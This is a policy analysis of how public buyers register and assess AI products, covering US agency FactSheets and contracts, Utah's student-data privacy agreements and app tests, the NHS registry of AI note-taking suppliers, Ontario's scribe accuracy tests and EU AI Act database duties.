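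| Training data | How the vendor trained the system, on what data, how often it adds more, and whether it obtained and licensed all of it legally |
| Test data | What data the vendor used for testing, and under what conditions |
| Model information | The general type of model, such as a large language model |
| Update procedure | How often the model changes, whether a customer can stay on the old one, and what documentation comes with a new version |
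| Inputs and outputs | What goes in, what comes out, and which other systems it connects to |
| Performance metrics | How the vendor measures performance, the current results, and how a customer can monitor them |
| Bias | Which biases the tool has and how it handles them |
| Robustness | How the system copes with unusual cases, and whether it learns from staff corrections |
| Optimal conditions | Where it works best, and how much data it needs |
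| Poor conditions | Where it works badly, which errors it can make, and what makes them more likely |
| Explanation | How the system explains its predictions, and whether the people affected can understand them |
| Jurisdiction | Any local, state or industry rules that matter |
| Data protection | Which security and privacy frameworks and certifications the vendor has |
| Monitoring | How someone can spot problems, and whether a person can overrule the output |
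| Managing bias | How the vendor or customer keeps bias under control |
| Studies | Whether the vendor or an independent party has studied bias or accuracy, and whether the agency can read the study |
| Reporting problems | How an agency can flag bias or poor performance |
| Accessibility | How people with disabilities can use the tool, and how it did against any usability standards |
| Responsible AI | Links to the vendor's policy or strategy |

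A buyer of the hypothetical note-taker would learn most from the answers on test data, performance and poor conditions. A good answer might be that the vendor compared 300,000 notes with recordings, found two severe errors, and saw more mistakes when several people spoke at once. But the form has no specific question about the number of cases tested, and many vendors would probably leave that number out.

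The form also has no field for the product's version number or its other customers. An agency could therefore learn how well a product works from a complete and honest FactSheet, but the FactSheet wouldn't help a regulator find the institutions using the product.

### Putting the answers into a contract

The coalition's vendor agreement is an addendum an agency attaches to its purchase contract. As Polsky and Doty describe it, the vendor must complete the FactSheet and keep it accurate, explain how the system produces its outputs, and demonstrate that it manages bias effectively. Early slides by the GovAI Coalition also list clauses on performance, oversight, notice, incident response and auditing.

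The duty to keep the FactSheet accurate is useful for software that changes every few months. It also strengthens the buyer's position if an answer turns out to be false, since the vendor has probably broken the contract rather than just exaggerated on a sales page. It helps much less with vague answers, such as a promise of "high accuracy" without a number, which commits the vendor to almost nothing.

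An agency can attach the addendum only if it negotiates a contract, so the coalition's clauses do not cover the staff-card purchases, free accounts and unchanged piggyback contracts that Johnson and colleagues found in their seven cities.

Most shared contracts seem to contain few provisions that would make vendors answerable. In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, Kim and Kesari (2026) classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Of these provisions, 77% were boilerplate, 5.3% dealt with transparency, such as audit rights and reporting, and 2.4% dealt with fairness and accountability. That is roughly one transparency provision per contract and one fairness or accountability provision for every two contracts. These counts don't measure the provisions' strength, and one firm right to audit may be worth more than several vague promises.

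Sharing a contract spreads its weaknesses as well as its strengths. In a 2023 dataset that Kim and Kesari used, states had negotiated more than four out of five AI contracts through the same cooperative purchasing platform, and the average contract lasted seven years. An omission by the first state can therefore affect many later buyers for years. The GovAI Coalition is trying to spread better terms the same way, and by August 2025 its members had submitted more than 100 cooperative contracts for others to use.

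Michigan's experience suggests that leaving terms out of a vendor contract can do harm. From 2013 to 2015, the state's automated unemployment system wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud. According to Kim and Kesari, neither the contract for that system nor the one for its replacement had meaningful terms on algorithmic transparency, bias testing or independent performance audits. A right to audit might have helped expose the errors sooner, but only if the agency had used it.

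European public buyers can use a set of non-binding model clauses, which a group of procurement specialists updated in March 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* describes a full version for high-risk AI systems and a light version for other systems that still call for transparency or an explanation of individual decisions. The light version lets a council avoid demanding a full risk-management file for a minor tool, but the council has to classify the product correctly first. The first draft of the clauses left out payment, intellectual property and liability, so a buyer needed a separate contract for those (European Commission, 2023).

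### What vendors wrote in their FactSheets

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined whether vendors' answers were useful to buyers. They collected 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, for about 20 hours in total. The vendors ranged from a one-person business to a company with up to 200 staff, and the agencies served places ranging from a town of about 20,000 people to a jurisdiction of more than five million.

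Two of the researchers scored the FactSheets from 1 to 3 on several aspects of transparency, using a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. They scored separately and then settled their disagreements. Vendors did best at explaining a product's purpose and limits, where 16 of the 39 got the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score and ten got the middle one. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

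Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 contained no performance results. In 18 of those, the vendor mentioned a measure but gave no number. Some vendors named a specific measure, such as word error rate, roughly the share of words a transcription tool gets wrong. A buyer would learn from this that the vendor knew how to test its product, but not how well the product performed.

Even the answers with numbers were hard to use. One vendor reported 90% accuracy "based on internal testing" without describing the test data. That figure would be as uncertain as the school's result for its dropout tool if the vendor had tested only 20 questions, but the 95% interval would be about 89% to 91% if it had tested 2,000. No vendor reported a test on a public dataset, so an agency couldn't compare two products on the same data. Another vendor answered the performance question with the time its product saved on writing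 reports, which matters to a buyer but doesn't show whether the reports were accurate.

When asked about governance, many vendors left fields blank, gave broken links or wrote that their procedures were still "in progress". The coalition mainly checks that a FactSheet is complete and leaves each agency to judge the quality of the answers.

The study has limits. All the interviewees came from organisations involved with the coalition or with evaluating AI for government, and the researchers were coalition volunteers. Vendors that avoid voluntary disclosure may well reveal less than the vendors studied. The scale wasn't designed for this form, so the researchers had to decide which answers counted towards each score. The exact scores are therefore debatable, but this hardly affects the finding that 21 FactSheets contained no results.

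### Why the form gets such thin answers

Vendors and agencies want different things from the FactSheet. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, so a FactSheet may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. One vendor told Kuehnert and colleagues that it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. A company that treats the form as an advertisement will describe the time its product saves and say little about errors.

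Agencies often want evidence that a product is safe and suitable, which requires the vendor to write about its failures. Their interest in technical detail varies. A finance specialist in a small city didn't care how the AI worked, only whether it solved the problem. Other officials admitted that their agencies might not have the expertise to interpret detailed answers.

Both sides also use the form to start a conversation. A privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it "felt safe in the relationship with us". Such honesty is easier in a private exchange than in a public registry. An earlier version of the form, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, warned vendors that their answers might become public. One vendor pointed out that even answers sent only to an agency can reach a competitor through a freedom of information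 request.

Keeping the answers confidential might encourage vendors to disclose more, but other agencies would then have less to compare, and vendors would lose the publicity that attracts some of them to the form. Confidentiality also wouldn't help vendors that don't have the information. Many build their products on another company's large model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. That company hasn't told them what data it used for training, and as customers they have little influence over it.

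Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the FactSheet to prepare follow-up questions and combining it with independent audits, trials and other customers' experience. They advise the coalition not to base a quality certificate on the form alone. This seems right, but following up takes staff. San José's privacy office approves low-risk purchases quickly. For high-risk ones, it requires an impact assessment, a FactSheet and a specialist review, followed by testing. Kim and Kesari note that the office has no dedicated budget line and argue that others could assign existing staff to the work. That would be difficult for a town whose only IT employee also handles routine technical support.

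### One agreement for many school districts

The Student Data Privacy Consortium's agreement covers a narrower subject, the data that a product collects about students. A report on Utah by Keith, Giboney and colleagues (2025), in *Utah EdTech App Data Collection and Sharing*, explains how districts share it:

1. A district that wants a product signs the standard agreement with the vendor.
2. In a section called Exhibit B, the vendor marks the types of student data it will collect. Utah's version has 79 options, including names, email addresses and grades.
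3. If the vendor and the first district also accept Exhibit E, an optional section, any other district in the state can adopt the agreement by signing that exhibit.
4. The documents go into the consortium's online registry, where other districts can find them.

The researchers downloaded 3,162 Utah documents from the registry. Of these, 911 were original agreements and 2,251 were adoptions by other districts, an average of about two and a half adoptions per original. A small district doesn't have to hire a lawyer to get the terms that a larger one negotiated, and the vendor doesn't have to negotiate again.

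The Student Data Privacy Consortium reports that districts in 40 states take part and that they have signed or adopted more than 222,000 standard agreements since 2016. It estimates that this has saved districts and vendors over $111 million. The calculation assumes that each agreement would otherwise have taken an hour of legal work on each side at $250 an hour:

222,000 × 2 × $250 = $111 million.

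The true saving could be lower, because some districts would otherwise have accepted the vendor's terms without negotiating. Those districts gained protection but saved no legal fees.

New York's page in the Student Data Privacy Consortium's *SDPC Resource Registry* lists 676 participating districts and 49,752 agreements, an average of about 74 per district. An official who learned that a listed product was leaking data could look it up in the registry and call the districts that had signed agreements for it.

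The registry has grown this large partly because it saves its users work. A district that searches the consortium's registry may find a contract it can sign that afternoon, whereas a council that describes an algorithm in a public register mostly helps other people. Utah's law also requires each district to maintain a list of the outside companies that receive identifiable student data, and the registry is one way to do so. State officials review the districts' compliance every autumn and train those that fall short.

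### What the registry leaves out

None of the 48 types of data that vendors marked in Utah's agreements shows a product's version or whether it contains AI. A spelling game and a chatbot that both collect names and grades could have the same entries. If a vendor adds a chatbot to software a district already uses, and the chatbot needs no new types of data, nobody has an obvious reason to sign a new agreement.

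An agreement shows that a district was prepared to use a product, but not that its teachers use it. Districts may have abandoned some products in the registry years ago, and teachers may have free accounts with no agreement. The agreement also covers data, so it isn't evidence that a product teaches well or gives correct answers.

Districts vary widely in how much they record. When Keith and colleagues combined the registry with other lists and district websites in summer 2023, they found 2,386 products for Provo's school district and none for 12 other districts and charter schools. Many of the gaps reflected incomplete reporting, and some of those districts and schools have since filled them. The search produced 5,037 product names, or about 3,000 after the researchers merged misspellings and different versions. A regulator looking for one product would have to search for every likely spelling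 of its name.

### Do apps keep to their agreements?

In addition to collecting signatures, Utah compared what 100 apps did with what their vendors had promised. The State Board of Education worked on the comparison with Brigham Young University and Internet Safety Labs, a nonprofit testing group. The researchers chose a mix of widely used apps, apps with and without agreements, and apps with and without a login.

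Testers set up a profile of a student under 13, used each app for 15 to 20 minutes and recorded the data it sent over the internet. They identified the companies that received the data and compared the types of data with those marked in Exhibit B. The method is practical for a state agency because it doesn't require the vendor's code or permission.

Of 85 apps with standard agreements, 44 (52%) collected at least one type of data that the agreement didn't allow. Some apps are counted twice because the researchers tested student and teacher accounts separately, but counting each app once gives a similar result, 40 of 78 (51%). In 18 of the 44 cases, the app collected only one extra type of data. The worst app collected 13.

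Eleven of the 85 apps gave another company data that the agreement didn't even allow them to collect. The researchers also report that 36% of apps sent data to advertising companies, including one app that sent it to 54 of them.

Some of these findings have innocent explanations. A vendor may have filled in Exhibit B carelessly or changed the app after signing. Many apps sent advertisers a code that identifies a user across websites, and Exhibit B has no specific option for this code, so a vendor would have had to write it in under "other". The testers also sometimes used a consumer version of an app instead of the one sold to schools. Of the 36 vendors whose apps sent data to advertisers, 20 said that their student or education versions had no advertising, or no targeted advertising. Keith and colleagues couldn't tell which version most schools were using.

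The tests could also miss data sharing. The researchers tested one app twice, several months apart. It sent data to nine outside companies the first time, eight of them in advertising, and to none the second time. The vendor may have changed the app, or it may not have been due to send data during the second test. A clean result from a 20-minute test is therefore weak evidence that an app never shares data. Because the researchers didn't choose the apps at random, the 52% also isn't an estimate for all 3,000 products in Utah's schools.

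The state board then contacted the vendors, which took another ten months. Of 50 whose apps didn't match their Exhibit B, 31 signed a new agreement or promised to, 13 gave an adequate explanation, five didn't reply and one gave an answer that the board considered insufficient. A new agreement makes the record more accurate, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the data an app collects, since the vendor can mark more boxes. Seven vendors, however, changed their websites in response to concerns about advertising, or had already done so, typically by adjusting analytics or video settings or removing trackers.

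Vendors that responded adequately could have their names removed from the published report. This gave them a reason to cooperate, but it also prevents parents who read the report from identifying many of the apps with violations.

Utah's tests show how much shared testing strengthens a shared contract. One set of results served the whole state, so no district had to pay for its own laboratory. But testing a note-taker for rare, severe errors would be much harder than checking whether an app has sent out a birth date.

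### Does purchasing power change markets?

Supporters of these efforts hope that public buyers can improve products for everyone. Polsky and Doty, one of whom works for San José, argue that technology companies don't want to build substantially different products for different cities, and that state and local agencies are a large group of customers. If enough agencies demand the same terms, a vendor will find it easier to meet them for every customer, so buyers that never asked for them will benefit too.

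The Utah results support this for companies that depend on schools. Most vendors contacted were willing to correct their agreements or explain the differences, and products designed for education generally handled student data better than ordinary commercial ones. Some of the less cooperative companies served schools only as a sideline. Loom, which makes video-messaging software, told the state board that its new owner didn't allow agreements for particular customers or products. A district could refuse to use Loom, but losing that district would probably make little difference to the owner.

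The evidence from Utah also shows that some vendors offer different versions of a product to different customers. Seven vendors had free and paid versions that differed in advertising, and six treated their education versions differently from their standard ones. A vendor can therefore satisfy demanding customers with a special version and leave the ordinary one unchanged. A school that uses the free version may believe that the agreement protects its students when it covers only the paid one. The vendors with such agreements were willing to make this clear in future copies.

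The GovAI Coalition's 900 member agencies don't have the bargaining power of a single customer, because each still makes its own purchases and a vendor that refuses one agency's terms can sell to another. The coalition had received just over 50 FactSheets by August 2025, few compared with the roughly 3,000 products in Utah's schools. If the coalition's purchasing power were already changing the market, more vendors should be publishing test results, but most of the 39 FactSheets had none.

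Unrealistic demands can also delay or sink negotiations, according to *Contract clauses*, Open Contracting Partnership's guide for public buyers. The guide adds that even a strict contract can't guarantee that nothing goes wrong. A small council that insists on full details of the training data may end up with no product, or its staff may use one through free accounts.

Buyers have the most influence before they sign a contract and when it comes up for renewal. Kim and Kesari recommend shorter contracts and a rule of "no test, no renewal", under which the vendor of a high-risk system would have to provide fresh evidence to keep the customer. A single clinic could make the same threat over its note-taker, but the vendor could easily do without one clinic, whereas losing all 900 would be much more serious. School districts can organise such pressure more easily because they can look up who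 else has signed with the same vendor in the consortium's registry.

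## What does the NHS list of AI note-taking suppliers tell a clinic?

NHS England, the body that runs the health service in England, publishes a list of companies that sell AI note-takers. The list shows a clinic which companies say they meet NHS standards, but not who else uses a product, which version they have or how often the notes are wrong.

### From warning to registry

UK family doctors (GPs) have taken up AI note-takers quickly. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 1,003 GPs, found that 14% used one in August 2025. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, surveyed 598 GPs and found that 40% used one and another 23% had used one before. The two surveys reached different doctors, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, so the rise from 14% to 40% is only a rough measure of growth.

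NHS England published its first guidance, *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, on April 27, 2025. By June it was warning doctors about products that ignored NHS standards. In a letter quoted in Healthcare Management's *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*, Alec Price-Forbes, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, wrote that such products were "still being widely used in clinical practice" and that many of the vendors approaching NHS organisations had not complied with basic standards. According to Patient Safety Learning (2025), NHS England also warned that the local hospital trust, practice or individual clinician would be liable for using a non-compliant product.

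A practice that received this warning still had to work out which vendors complied. NHS England opened its supplier registry with 19 vendors on January 16, 2026, according to its announcement, *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026). By late April there were 23, according to Digital Health's *New AI-scribing firm added to NHS England's supplier registry* (2026). The current page, NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*, last edited on October 8, lists 30.

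Pulse's *GPs urged to use NHSE-listed AI transcription tools in patient consultations* lists the 19 original suppliers. Eighteen are still on the registry, some under slightly different names. Optum is missing, and the registry page gives no reason. The company may have withdrawn its product, or its paperwork may have lapsed. A clinic that chose Optum in January would have to notice the missing name and ask why.

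### What a vendor submits

The registry relies on self-certification, a vendor's own statement that it meets a standard, accepted without an independent test. The vendor supports the statement with documents. The February version of NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025), a notice to vendors, asks for ten items:

| Item | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Price list | Indicative prices |
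| Integration form | How the product connects to electronic patient records |
| Demonstration videos | Each capability, in up to three minutes |
| Performance and monitoring document | Compatibility, the model's accuracy, its limits and bias |
| Product material | How the product works and meets buyers' needs |
| Evidence of benefit | Results in the NHS, such as case studies or reports |
| Digital Technology Assessment Criteria | Clinical safety, data protection and other NHS standards, with certificates |
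| Device registration | Class 1, the lowest-risk class of medical device |
| Surveillance evidence | How the vendor monitors safety after the sale |
| Signed declaration | The vendor's word on capability, functionality and performance |

A clinic worried about errors would look first at the performance document, but the notice sets no maximum error rate and doesn't say how many notes a vendor should have tested. Vendors can demonstrate benefit with a case study about time saved, which doesn't show whether the notes were correct.

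A procurement hub checks the application for missing documents and gives feedback on the videos, normally within two weeks. The hub's staff see the product working, but in videos that the vendor made. The current version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes the organisation's role as "preliminary completion checks" and says that NHS England endorses none of the vendors.

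Even a check for completeness should keep out vendors with no safety file, which was one of the problems in June 2025. It also saves each practice from requesting the same certificates separately. Vendors have to keep their files up to date, and NHS organisations can read them through the hub. The public page gives only names, so a clinic outside the NHS would have to ask the vendor for the rest.

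NHS England states in the guidance that it endorses no vendor, but the publicity could easily lead a busy practice manager to think it has tested the products. The January announcement has "NHS backs AI notetaking" in its title and describes the technology as producing transcriptions "accurately".

Most of the safety work falls to the buyer. NHS England expects each organisation to appoint a clinical safety officer, write a safety case and a log of possible hazards, assess the effect on data protection, and audit the notes once the product is in use. It also wants them to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Pulse reports that the safety officer needs two days' training. A clinic with four doctors can ask its integrated care board, the local NHS planning body, for help, but the clinic remains responsible for the decision.

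Choosing a listed supplier may help a practice defend its decision. James Doake of MDDUS, which provides legal support to doctors, told Pulse that the list would help practices show they had acted responsibly. He added that liability would still depend on whether the doctor used the tool appropriately.

### The medical device requirement

For the registry's first six months, vendors had to show that their note-taker was registered as a Class 1 medical device. Since the June 2025 warning, NHS England had asked for at least this status for any product that summarises consultations, according to SSLMCs, a group of local GP committees.

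On July 29, 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), that undercut the requirement. Under the guidance, a product is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. Software that only transcribes or summarises a conversation for a clinician to review is not a medical device because its work is administrative.

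How a manufacturer markets a product can determine whether it is a medical device. The agency gives two examples of products that summarise consultations and work identically. Only one is a device, because its manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes", while the other manufacturer makes no medical claims.

NHS England edited its notice to vendors the same day. The July version of the *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* no longer lists Class 1 registration among the things vendors must demonstrate, though its opening paragraph still requires vendors to have it. A clinic reading the list in October therefore can't assume that every vendor on it sells a registered device.

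The change makes little difference to the evidence that the notes are accurate. UK rules require outside certification only for devices in Class 2a and above, so Class 1 registration never meant that anyone independent had tested the notes. But device manufacturers have a legal duty to monitor their products and report serious incidents, and this duty doesn't cover products that aren't devices.

The Royal College of Physicians objected that the regulator could treat similar technologies differently because of how companies market them. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, other critics argue that the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess.

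The agency's reasoning works well as long as the summary matches the conversation. When it doesn't, an administrative tool can put a diagnosis in a patient's record. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a patient in England whose test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage. The note-taker dropped the word "null", and the patient was told that they had the condition. The MHRA recognises that such software can invent information, but doesn't consider that an unintended output alone gives the product a medical purpose.

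### Can a practice buy from a vendor that isn't listed?

Practices can buy from vendors that aren't on the list. When Pulse asked whether practices had to choose from it, NHS England answered that final assurance and decisions rest with the local NHS organisation. Its guidance advises against signing a contract before checking that the vendor meets national and local requirements. It also limits pilots to four months and doesn't exempt vendors from compliance during them.

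In April 2026 Buckinghamshire Healthcare, a hospital trust, signed a contract for AI note-taking in its outpatient department with System C, a supplier that was not on the list. Digital Health reports that System C was not listed because it first had to be in live use with a customer, to provide evidence of adoption and value. An unlisted product may therefore be new rather than unsafe, although its buyer will have less evidence to examine.

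Other buyers accept bids only from suppliers on the list. Berkshire Healthcare requires every bidder to be certified under the registry, according to a 2026 notice on Stotles, a website that tracks public tenders. The trust also plans to assess bidders' capabilities itself. Without that assessment, a buyer would be relying on little more than the vendors' own statements.

### Who counts the practices?

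The ten items that vendors submit don't include a customer list, even though one of the registry's stated aims is to help monitor real-world use. NHS England could ask vendors for that list without involving the practices.

NHS England's South East region tried to count users in mid-2025 and had to ask the vendors. NHS England's *AI in General Practice* (2025) reports that a contractor, Redmoor Health, contacted 46 companies about 54 AI and automation products and received information on about 60% of the products. Some companies refused to share information because they considered it commercially sensitive.

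Vendors answered the regional survey for only two of the five AI note-takers it covered. They reported 222 practices using them, 163 with Accurx and 59 with Tortus, in a region of about 650 practices. Heidi Health didn't respond. In the national survey of GPs that August, 86% of those using a note-taker used Heidi, so the regional count probably missed many practices.

The count may also be too high for the vendors that did answer. The report links Accurx's large share to its strategy of switching on the note-taker wherever practices had its desktop software with a particular patient record system. Some of the 163 practices may therefore have had the note-taker without using it.

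No comparable national count appears to be public. Stanciuc writes that 27 note-takers are in use across the health service in England, but even if that figure is right, it is the number of products, not the number of practices using them. A regional purchase could produce a better record. Robinson (2026), in *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care*, reports that NHS England Midlands has chosen Heidi as its sole supplier. Orders under that arrangement could show which organisations in the region have the product, but they would not include practices that bought something else.

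Care Quality Commission inspectors can ask about a practice's note-taker but don't have to. The guidance says they "may consider" whether a practice has deployed technology safely, trained its staff and set up a way to report problems. It doesn't mention recording the product's name and version or sending them to a central list.

### How often are the notes wrong?

Independent evidence from Canada and the UK shows that AI note-takers make errors often enough to need attention, but it doesn't provide a reliable error rate per note. In the most direct test, the procurement agency Supply Ontario assessed note-takers before adding them to a list of approved vendors. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, 2026) describes the results.

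Supply Ontario gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings of conversations between health professionals and patients. Medical professionals then compared each vendor's notes with what the speakers had said. All 20 of the vendors that won approval had made mistakes:

- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that the doctor had found no masses.
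- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one recording, including six that did so in both.

These figures are counts of vendors, not notes. If each vendor produced one note per recording, there were 40 notes, and between 12 and 24 of them (30% to 60%) contained the wrong drug. That range doesn't apply to ordinary consultations, because the agency used only two scripts and may have made them difficult on purpose. The approved list took effect in April 2025, so the products have probably changed too.

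The test may also have made the vendors' products look better than they are. The vendors processed the recordings themselves and sent in the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. The auditors pointed out that a vendor could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result.

Doctors who use these products report both benefits and errors. Of the 141 users in *Ambient AI in primary care*, 45 (32%) said errors occurred often or always, and 20 (14%) reported errors with significant to critical implications. They saw errors most often when several people spoke, when patients had complex histories and when the consultation was not in English. Yet 55% rated the notes as better than standard ones, though a note can be more complete than one a doctor types in a hurry and still contain a wrong dose.

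The survey measured only errors that doctors noticed. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) reports several cases in which patients found mistakes that a health professional had missed. In one, the patient recognised a misdiagnosis in a summary because they worked in health care themselves. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, collected 44 stories from people who chose to send them in, so the stories show what can go wrong but not how often.

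Patients can't be expected to catch the rest. Healthwatch England also commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults, and of the 2,795 who had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of an AI note-taker being used. Many of their doctors may not have used one, but patients who don't know about the software have less reason to check their notes for its mistakes.

Doctors' review can fail even where the rules require it. Fortune (2025) reported that an AI tool in the low-risk device class added a false diagnosis to an NHS patient's record. A clinician was supposed to check the output first, but the practice apparently did not correct the errors before they entered the record.

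NHS England's main evidence for the technology is about time. A study it sponsored at nine London sites evaluated more than 17,000 patient encounters with an AI note-taker. Clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, and appointments were 8.2% shorter. NHS England's announcement gives no error rate, although with so many encounters, researchers could have learned a great deal about accuracy by comparing a random sample of notes with recordings.

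Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether AI note-takers lead to more or fewer mistakes than clinicians' own notes. A practice needs this comparison to decide whether to use them at all, because banning the software means going back to notes that also contain errors. Health Innovation West Midlands' *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)*, updated in November 2026, still describes the technology's impact on cost and safety as not well understood.

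### What outside assessment adds

In Ontario's scheme, a public agency tested every product on the same recordings, and medical professionals judged the results. The NHS registry doesn't do this for small buyers, and a single clinic could not have persuaded 20 vendors to take part in such a test.

The agency then gave the results little weight. Accuracy was worth 20 points out of 530, or 4%, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159, or 30%. Approval required 371 points, with no minimum for any criterion. A vendor could have scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls and still reached 437. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

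Other parts of the scheme relied on self-certification, as the NHS registry does. Vendors first attested that they met the basic requirements. Eleven of the 20 approved vendors had not submitted an outside security audit or certificate, and the agency accepted their declarations that they had the necessary documents. It asked vendors to describe how they controlled bias but didn't ask for test results.

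A clinic choosing from Ontario's list would therefore have known that a product was approved, but not whether it had recorded the wrong drug in the test. The auditors' published totals don't identify the 12 vendors whose products made this error. Clinicians in Ontario, like those in England, can also buy products that aren't on the list.

The auditors recommended giving accuracy more weight, setting minimum scores and requiring live demonstrations. They also cited England as a good example, because NHS England had told organisations to use only note-takers registered as Class 1 medical devices. Eleven weeks later, the MHRA announced that many of these note-takers weren't medical devices.

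The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, considers the errors a manageable risk if buyers are disciplined and people review the notes. That view is reasonable for mistakes a doctor can spot straight away, such as an unfamiliar drug name, but less convincing for omissions.

A larger version of Ontario's test would not cost much. At the earlier estimate of ten minutes per note and $100 an hour, checking 300 notes from each of the 30 vendors on the NHS list would take 1,500 hours and cost about $150,000. A sample of that size would be enough to expose common errors. If NHS England published each vendor's results, a clinic could compare products before buying.

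Such a test would not settle a claim about rare errors, and a single clinic has too few notes to check one. Expanding the test to 300,000 notes per vendor would raise its cost to about $150 million. Pooling the audits that practices are already supposed to carry out would be cheaper. NHS England plans more guidance on evaluation and monitoring, according to its *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*. To collect the audits for a particular product, NHS England would also need to know which practices use it.

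## What do AI laws require vendors to report?

New York's hiring law puts no duties on vendors, but the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires the vendor of a high-risk AI system to enter the product in a public EU database, monitor its performance and report serious incidents. The database will name products and the public bodies that use them, but not private users. AI note-takers and many other everyday products will not appear in it.

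The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed most duties for high-risk systems and shortened one of the registration forms.

### Which products count as high-risk?

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describe two ways AI can be classified as high-risk. AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, can be high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Other AI products are high-risk if the vendor intends them for a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex covers eight areas, including education, employment and essential public services, and names particular uses in each, such as evaluating what pupils have learned. Only Annex III products go into the EU database.

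Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the vendor's intended purpose determines whether a system is high-risk. Having a person check the output doesn't change the classification, and neither does the weight an employer gives a product's score, though that weight matters in New York.

A vendor can still exempt a product with an Annex III use if it poses no significant risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) lists four conditions, and meeting one is enough:

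- The product performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The exemption never covers a product that profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate them, for example to predict how well they will do a job.

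These conditions are open to interpretation. Under the Act's introductory text, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, software that flags anomalies in a teacher's grading pattern may be exempt. But the Commission's draft guidelines deny the exemption to a similar tool that looks for inconsistencies in recruiters' decisions, because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The vendor of the grading software would need to show that it examines the marks and doesn't profile the teacher. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such a question.

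The vendor initially decides on its own how to classify its product. It must document its reasoning before selling the product, and national authorities can ask for the document. An authority can fine a vendor that misclassified a product to avoid the rules, but only after finding the product.

### What goes into the database

Under the European Commission's *Article 49* text, vendors register a product before putting it on the market, and public bodies register their use before it begins. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* text sets out a different form for each case:

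| Information | Vendor of a high-risk system | Vendor claiming an exemption | Public-sector deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and contact details | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Product | Trade name and a traceable reference | Trade name and a traceable reference | Link to the vendor's entry |
| Intended purpose | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data used and how the system works | Brief description | No | No |
| Status, such as on sale or recalled | Yes | Yes | No |
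| Member states where it is available | Yes | Deleted in 2026 | No |
| Grounds for exemption | Not applicable | Condition only; summary deleted in 2026 | Not applicable |
| Outside body's certificate | If the product needs one | No | No |
| Declaration that it meets the Act's rules | Yes | No | No |
| Instructions for use | Yes | No | No |
| Impact assessments | No | No | Summaries |
| Vendor's customers | No | No | Only the deployer itself |

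artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII* preserves the wording of the two deleted fields. One asked for a short summary of why the vendor considered the product not to be high-risk. The other asked for the member states where the product was available.

A vendor with 900 customers in France, Spain and Portugal would enter three country names on the high-risk form. A regulator could see that the product was on sale in Portugal, but not whether two Portuguese schools used it or 200. The vendor would know the number but wouldn't have to report it on the form.

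The form also has no separate field for the version. A careful vendor could include a version number in the "unambiguous reference" that makes the system traceable, and vendors have to keep their entries up to date. How well the entries track versions will depend largely on whether authorities accept one reference for a product that changes every month.

The instructions for use may be the most useful item for a buyer. Article 13 of the Act requires them to include the level of accuracy a customer can expect and the measures the vendor used to test it. A school could therefore compare accuracy figures for rival grading tools without asking either vendor, which it can't do with most of the FactSheets that American agencies collect. The figures would still come from the vendors themselves. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the database, only biometric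 systems need a certificate from an outside body for registration, and vendors of grading tools and CV screeners assess their own compliance.

### What public bodies have to enter

A public body that uses a high-risk Annex III system selects the vendor's entry in the database and registers its own use. These registrations are the closest thing in the Act to a list of a product's users. Because the public body links to an existing entry instead of typing a name, the database should avoid the misspellings that inflated Utah's list of school software. The European Commission's *Article 71* text also calls for machine-readable information, so a researcher should be able to count a product's public users without opening every entry.

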